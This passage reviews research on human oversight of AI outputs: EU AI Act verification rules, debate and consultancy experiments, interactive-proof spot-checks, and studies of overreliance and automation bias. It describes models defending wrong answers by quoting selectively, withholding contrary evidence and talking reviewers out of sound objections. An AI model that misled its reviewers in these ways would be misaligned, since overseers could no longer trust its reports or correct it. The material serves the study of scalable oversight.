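The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

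The Act's explanatory text allows both people to work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. The second check may therefore be less independent than it sounds. If both answer to a manager who wants quick matches, they face the same pressure to confirm them. Ramsay and colleagues found that auditors became firmer when they expected a strict second partner, but the Act doesn't require the second person to be strict.

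These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and remote biometric identification. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

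## Letting a second model argue the other side

A reviewer who challenges a model usually hears only the model's reply. If a second model argued against the output, the reviewer could compare two arguments instead of resisting one. Researchers test this idea with two set-ups. In consultancy, one expert, usually a model, argues for one answer, and a less informed judge decides whether to accept that answer. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one.

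Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Debate depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy as the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, which trains models on human approval.

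Consultancy experiments also recreate the situation in which a model argues for its own output, because the judge can question the consultant but hears nobody else. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. But in most of these experiments the researchers assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model defends the answer it chose, as it would in a real workplace. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to Roger (2024), who also wanted to train the model to make its justifications convincing. Later researchers, including Recchia and colleagues, mostly left that training out, so their consultants may be less persuasive than Roger intended.

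### Judges who couldn't read the story

Michael and colleagues asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories that only the experts had read. Experts could back up their arguments with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as experts and judges, were students from New York University's debate team.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate made no clear difference.

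*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from models on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and judges saw the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Both set-ups had the same word limit, so the higher accuracy after a debate didn't come from having more to read.

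The researchers then varied how persuasive the experts were, with a model as the judge. The judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, so choosing the most persuasive version mainly helps a consultant defending a wrong one. In a debate, the opponent becomes more persuasive too.

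If the same is true of human judges, a more capable model could make one-sided review worse even as it makes fewer mistakes. The evidence on human judges is more limited. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges did worse with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4, but only by six points.

### How consultants hid the evidence

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every wrong judgement. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their failed consultancies. The consultants often quoted real sentences that fitted their answer and left out the ones that didn't.

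Many judges suspected this and asked for contrary evidence, but the reply told them little. Suppose a reviewer asks whether a contract contains any exceptions to its refund rule, and the model replies that it found none. The reviewer can't tell from that reply whether there are no exceptions or the model is hiding one. An opponent who has read the contract can quote the exception if there is one.

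Part of debate's advantage comes from retrieving evidence rather than reasoning better about it, and a reviewer who can open the source, such as a contract, can find the same evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the relevant passage. Debate is therefore probably most useful when the source is too long or technical for the reviewer to search.

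The marked quotations also mattered. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

### Judges who already had an opinion

The judges in those experiments started with no view of their own, so they had no sound objection to drop. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a reviewer's situation. The researchers recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then judged the claim again.

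Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate's advantage was clearest among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The breakdown of the consultancies approximates a concession rate. Judges who were right gave up their answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it, while judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right. Some of this switching was ordinary wavering, because about 10% of judges abandoned a right answer even when the consultant agreed with them.

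The next table compares the set-ups by how confident the judge was at the start.

| Initial confidence | Right answers abandoned, consultancy | Right answers abandoned, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 12% | 54% | 62% |
| Moderate | 36% | 20% | 47% | 50% |
| Strong | 27% | 13% | 42% | 33% |

At every level of confidence, judges abandoned far fewer right answers after a debate. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences in how many wrong answers judges corrected were not. So debate seems to have helped judges keep their right answers without making them more stubborn about their wrong ones, which is what a review procedure should do. One likely reason is that one side in a debate always argues for the judge's answer.

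*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after one session of debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

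These figures are better evidence that debate helps people than that it beats consultancy. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups that small could easily be chance. The debate group also began below the 50% that guessing would give, so it would probably have improved a little just by answering again.

Pooling several people's judgements helped more than having them talk. When the researchers combined the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. An organisation with several reviewers should probably collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

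### When the judge is also a model

Debate helped the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested much less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be talked out of right answers. Kim and Khashabi found that AI reviewers also tend to yield to rebuttals.

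Elasky and colleagues studied when debate does help AI judges. All their judges were models, so the results apply more to automated grading than to human reviewers. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution without a critic.

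Debate improved the judgements in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The scores rose mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, while rejecting about as many right ones as before.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was added. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human reviewer could make the same mistake by weighing the critic's argument as a second opinion instead of checking its claims.

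The critic's opening statement gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If that holds for people, a reviewer could read the output and one independent critique, check the critique's points, and decide without reading the model's defence.

### How often the model is wrong

Assigned-side consultancy makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which is far more often than a useful model would be wrong. As Recchia and colleagues point out, this gives researchers equal numbers of right and wrong answers to compare, but it also makes deferring to the model look like a very poor strategy. A judge who always deferred would score 50% in the experiment, but 90% with a model that is right 90% of the time.

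Rahman and colleagues found that judges reached the right answer in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. The table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and assumes that debate gives 70% accuracy for both right and wrong outputs.

| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 63 | 145 | 208 |
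| Debate | 30 | 269 | 299 |
| Accepting everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Debate still catches the most errors, but it now produces more mistakes in total than consultancy. Debate is the better choice only if accepting a wrong output is more than about 3.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The two set-ups produce equal numbers of mistakes when about 70% of the model's outputs are right.

Real reviewers would behave differently if they knew the model was usually right, so the table is an illustration rather than a forecast. But it shows that a ten-point advantage in an experiment where half the answers were wrong can't be applied directly to ordinary review.

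Assigning sides may also distort the results in the opposite direction. Elasky and colleagues argue that consultancy can look artificially weak when a model has to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers: judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. These experiments could therefore overstate how often a reviewer faces a defence of a wrong answer, and understate how convincing that defence would be if the model had produced the answer itself.

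### What the opponent has to be able to do

Debate also needs an opponent that can find the flaw. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) says the theory of debate assumes that the two models are equally able, that they have proper incentives to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. Experimenters can make sure one side is right by giving it the right answer, but an organisation can't do this because it doesn't know the answer. An opponent that shares the model's blind spots will miss the same errors, which is a particular risk when one model writes the arguments for both answers.

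Even a capable opponent can lose to an argument so long or complicated that nobody can find its flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An opponent told to attack every output will also attack the correct ones. A critic that is free to agree, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, avoids some of these needless objections.

### Relying on checks instead of arguments

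Another approach uses a single model and gives its arguments no weight. It comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weak "verifier" that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions whose answers are easy to check. If it chooses them at random, a prover with a false claim will probably get one wrong eventually, however clever it is.

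Zhang and colleagues apply this to a person reviewing a model's work. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser reviews it as follows:

1. Before talking to the model, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker mustn't overlap.
2. The organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the model to point to the relevant entries.
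3. The organiser compares those entries with the original records. If the requirement isn't met, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. If it is met, the organiser draws again, and accepts the schedule after enough passes. If time runs out first, the organiser rejects it.

The number of passes depends on how likely a false claim is to survive one check. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim survives when the organiser makes no mistakes, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly. A false claim then survives one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The organiser runs enough passes for the product of these probabilities to fall below an error rate chosen in advance.

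Suppose every bad schedule breaks at least 20 of 100 requirements, so *q* is 0.8. An organiser who performs 99% of checks correctly needs 14 passes to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. If the model always points to the right entries, a good schedule has at least an 87% chance of being accepted after all 14. If the organiser performs only 95% of checks correctly, the review needs 15 passes, and the minimum chance of accepting a good schedule falls to 46% because each check is another chance to misread something.

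The protocol works badly when a single conflict can ruin the schedule. Each random check would then have a 1% chance of finding the conflict, and even a perfect organiser would need 299 checks, about three times the work of going through the whole list once. A few checks are enough only if a false claim causes errors in many places, or if one check covers many places at once.

Some checks of the latter kind come from mathematics. To test whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would let a wrong product through at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% if the reviewer did the whole multiplication by hand. They assumed how difficult each task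 is for a person rather than testing it with participants.

Chen and colleagues study a more general version, in which an automatic verifier occasionally consults a human expert. Their spot-checks work if errors in a small share of the expert's judgements would not change the final answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) presents a more efficient method for similar tasks, which lets the verifier return the model to an earlier point in the exchange and continue differently. Its only experiment so far is preliminary and uses images of handwritten digits.

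Under the rule proposed by Zhang and colleagues, a failed check ends the review, so the reviewer never has to decide whether the model's defence is convincing. This gives the reviewer no chance to back down, but the model also can't correct a reviewer who has misread a record. Letting the reviewer repeat a failed check against the records would be a sensible compromise, though the error calculation would have to account for repeated checks.

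Many outputs, such as the advice on which clothing brand to invest in, can't be broken down into a complete list of requirements. But whether a court decision exists has a definite answer that a lawyer can look up. Under this rule, Schwartz's failed search for *Varghese* would have ended the review, whatever ChatGPT replied.

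## Other review procedures tested on people judging a model's answers

Reviewers can read the model's own arguments for both answers, look things up outside the chat, or write down their judgement before seeing the model's. Employers can also pay them for accuracy. None of these procedures needs a second model or a full list of requirements. Researchers have tested all of them, but rarely against a model that keeps defending a wrong answer.

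### Arguments for both answers

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had already answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

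Participants first gave their own answer as a probability, then questioned the model freely and answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. They weren't allowed to look anything up. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's first answer. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved.

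Participants' accuracy depended heavily on whether the model's first answer was right. When that answer was wrong, they ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases (38%). When it was right, they agreed with it about 82% of the time (calculated from their overall accuracy). So compared with copying the model's first answer, they avoided 72 errors but rejected about 103 right answers. Questioning the model was better than copying it only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

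When the model was wrong, people who had read the two-sided arguments were right more often, by a margin that chance is very unlikely to explain, and they did no measurably worse when the model was right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so someone should repeat it.

The arguments may have worked by making people more cautious in general. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds participants gave the model's answer by about five without the arguments and by about three with them. The arguments didn't measurably widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far towards wrong ones. A reviewer can lose some confidence in a right answer and still accept it, which would explain why the extra caution did so little damage.

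In this procedure, GPT-3.5 could defend its answers when participants challenged them, but nobody had instructed it to persist. The researchers didn't count how often participants dropped a sound objection.

### How people overruled a wrong model

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer after the model first got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so participants didn't have to overrule it. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, rule-breaking or apparent luck. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both.

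The instructions had suggested such methods, warning that the model tended not to contradict itself and advising participants to reset the conversation and ask again. For example, a reviewer could open a new chat and ask about one legal rule that the model had relied on, without mentioning the case. If the new answer states the rule differently, the reviewer has reason to doubt the model's earlier argument.

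This method finds errors only when the model's answers are inconsistent. A model that has learned a fact incorrectly may repeat the error in every new chat, as Tran found, and a reviewer could take the agreement as confirmation.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The best participant's method raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That participant had held long conversations that led the model to reconsider. Longer replies similarly helped the models in Lee's tests. The method seems to improve the model's answer more than the reviewer's ability to judge it.

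### Why longer conversations went with wrong answers

An earlier experiment had made cross-examination look more effective. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

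Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with fewer right answers on factual exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right, and participants did best when they sent the model no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

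People probably asked the model more about questions they found hard, and would have got more of those wrong anyway, so this doesn't show that talking to the model made them less accurate. Recchia and colleagues think many participants just gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without detecting any of the model's errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and the model is right 60% of the time, both on those 40 and on the rest. The person alone would get about 55 right, including lucky guesses, and the model would get 60. Together they would get 76. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 97, only two more than the model alone.

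Conversation length showed no link to accuracy on the reading-comprehension questions. Participants had five minutes and a story too long to finish, so they seldom already knew the answer, which the strategy requires. Bowman's result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary reviewers can find a model's mistakes by arguing with it.

### Looking things up outside the chat

Someone who can consult other sources should be harder to mislead. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and gave a second. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

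Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word meant. Their final accuracy was 73% and the others' was 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. After 20 minutes of research per question, both groups were about as accurate as they would have been if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

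Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. This increase was smaller than the one for right answers, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen.

Suppose a right answer rests on five true claims, and a wrong answer rests on four true claims and one false one. A reader who is 75% confident that an answer is right checks two of its claims at random. If both are true, the reader can reasonably become about 83% confident. But when the answer is wrong, the reader will find the false claim 40% of the time and reject the answer, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 50%.

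Recchia and colleagues found that participants often became more confident when their research hadn't specifically contradicted GPT-4, which may explain their mistakes. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. But finding no error is weak evidence that there is none if the search would probably have missed it anyway.

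GPT-4's research questions were also poor guides. For the answers it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and got 73% right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others did hardly better than guessing. The group is too small to show that seeing the model's answer does harm, but its results suggest that a reviewer could research first and read the answer afterwards without losing much.

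An organisation could then compare the two answers. If the researcher is right 73% of the time, the model 75%, and their errors are unrelated, the answers they agree on will be right about 89% of the time. The cases where they disagree, nearly 40% of the total, would go to an expert. In practice, a hard question is likely to mislead both, so the answers they agree on would be right less often than this.

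The main participants judged a fixed written answer, so the experiment can't show whether outside research protects people from a model that argues back. They also weren't experts in the subjects, and the researchers warn that the bias may be weaker where answers are easier to evaluate. Looking up a court decision, as Schwartz did, is a much easier check.

### Recording a judgement first

Many people recommend that reviewers form their own view before reading the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this on 70 American doctors who used a customised version of GPT-4 to diagnose patients from written cases. One group could use the model from the start. Doctors in the other group wrote down their answers first and then gave them to the model, which compared them with its own and criticised both. Doctors who didn't know which group an answer came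 from graded the results.

| | Model first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The differences in score and time were not statistically significant. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the doctors who judged the case before seeing the model's opinion took about a minute and a half longer per case, and that difference was significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored about nine points higher.

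This may reflect the model more than the procedure. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, while the doctors scored 75% before consulting it, so moving towards its view usually helped. The scores also combine cases of good and bad advice, so a procedure that protected doctors from the model's occasional errors could still show no benefit on average. Among the doctors who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12. In some of those 12, the doctors may have been wrong to give way to the model.

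The doctors could also discuss the case freely with GPT-4, which makes this trial more like an argument than most. But a third of those who judged first never discussed the case with it, and all of them still changed something in their answers.

Judging first caused another problem because the doctors pasted their answers into the chat. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but in a sample of 29 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's suggestions 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where it hadn't seen a doctor's answers. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should therefore keep their own answer out of the chat until the model has given its answer.

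Flawed advice from a model can worsen doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even when they have been trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors received either error-free or flawed recommendations from a model. Those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. All the doctors had AI training, so we can't tell whether it helped.

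*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that doctors and laypeople deferred more when they saw an AI recommendation before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when doctors saw a language model's explanation first. This is compatible with the trial by Everett and colleagues, because deferring more to a model that is usually right can leave the average score unchanged or improve it. The finding concerns a recommendation with an explanation, not a continuing argument.

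The benefit of waiting may also depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied when 393 people could use a model on a critical-thinking task. Having it early or throughout helped people who were short of time but made those with enough time do worse. The University of Chicago's computer science department reports that people who had the model from the beginning went back to the source documents less once they started writing. These participants were doing their own work with a model's help, so the results apply only indirectly to someone checking finished output.

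None of these experiments shows that recording a judgement helps people keep it under pressure. All the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues recorded their judgements, and many still gave up correct answers. No group skipped this step, so it is possible that participants would have given way even more often without it.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying reviewers is easy, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus. The offer had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how much they deferred to the model. But the bonus didn't directly reward right answers. To earn it, participants had to question the model in a way that made another model at least 10 points more accurate when it imitated them, and none did.

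The second experiment used a more direct incentive, paying the last 39 participants $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions, on top of $17.50 for every question they completed. Those without GPT-4's research questions were right 74% of the time, the same as similar earlier participants without this bonus. Even with the bonus, research made people more confident in wrong answers. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment either.

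Shaw and Nave report a larger effect in experiments on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The three experiments had 1,372 participants in total, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. According to Shimabukuro (2026), whose article was written with help from Claude, people overrode the AI's wrong answers 20% of the time without incentives and 42% of the time with them.

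Participants who received the incentives apparently also received feedback on their answers, so payment may not explain all of the improvement. Even then, they followed the wrong answer more often than not. The study measured whether people overrode an answer, not whether they kept an objection after the model defended itself. The paid quiz takers in the study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues did face a model that argued, but that study had no unpaid comparison group.

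Reviewers also need to be able to say they can't tell whether an output is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. When people could ask an AI for advice, they almost never declined. The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and gave nothing for declining. This didn't make people significantly more likely to decline.

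Under that scheme, people gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer cost 40 cents instead, they would need to be more than 80% confident. An organisation that wants reviewers to admit doubt could use a similar penalty for approving errors, but the study didn't test a penalty that large. The study also looked at advice that people could request, not at a model replying to their objections.

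### Behaviour that signals overreliance

An organisation might also look for signs that a reviewer is relying too much on the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used GPT-4 for three tasks. The participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each attempt.

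The researchers had planted errors in GPT-4's answers and told it to justify them if anyone asked, so this experiment, unlike most in this section, used a model that argued back. They measured overreliance mainly by how many of the errors ended up in people's work or, in the ranking task, by how much worse people did with GPT-4 than without it.

| Task | People who relied heavily on GPT-4 | People who relied on it less |
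|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, with little editing | Copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Article and trip | No distinctive pattern at the start | Read the task carefully before starting |
| Ranking | Went back to GPT-4 for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Article | Moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
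| Ranking | Paused, questioned GPT-4, then accepted its answer | Pattern absent |

The last row comes closest to a reviewer backing down. One participant reported discussing "the reasons for my disagreement" with GPT-4 and said that "it convinced me". Another question from this group was "But there is no air on the moon?", which would be a sound objection to the planted claim that matches are crucial there. These people had noticed that something might be wrong, but they took their doubts back to GPT-4 even though the experiment gave them access to a search engine.

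Only nine people showed this pattern, and only in the ranking task. The software sorted the recordings into 154 groups of similar behaviour. Only 18 were both reliable and clearly linked to high or low reliance, so some of the patterns may not appear in another sample. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they have too little data to predict who will rely too much. People may also copy quickly because they are short of time, and copying is sensible when the answer is good.

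A manager therefore shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they paste text. If a reviewer keeps asking the model about the same doubtful point, that would be a better reason to offer help. The researchers suggest that software could respond by pointing the user to other sources, although they haven't tested this. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident even in the wrong ones, so the software should probably ask users to look for evidence against the model's answer rather than just opening a search page.
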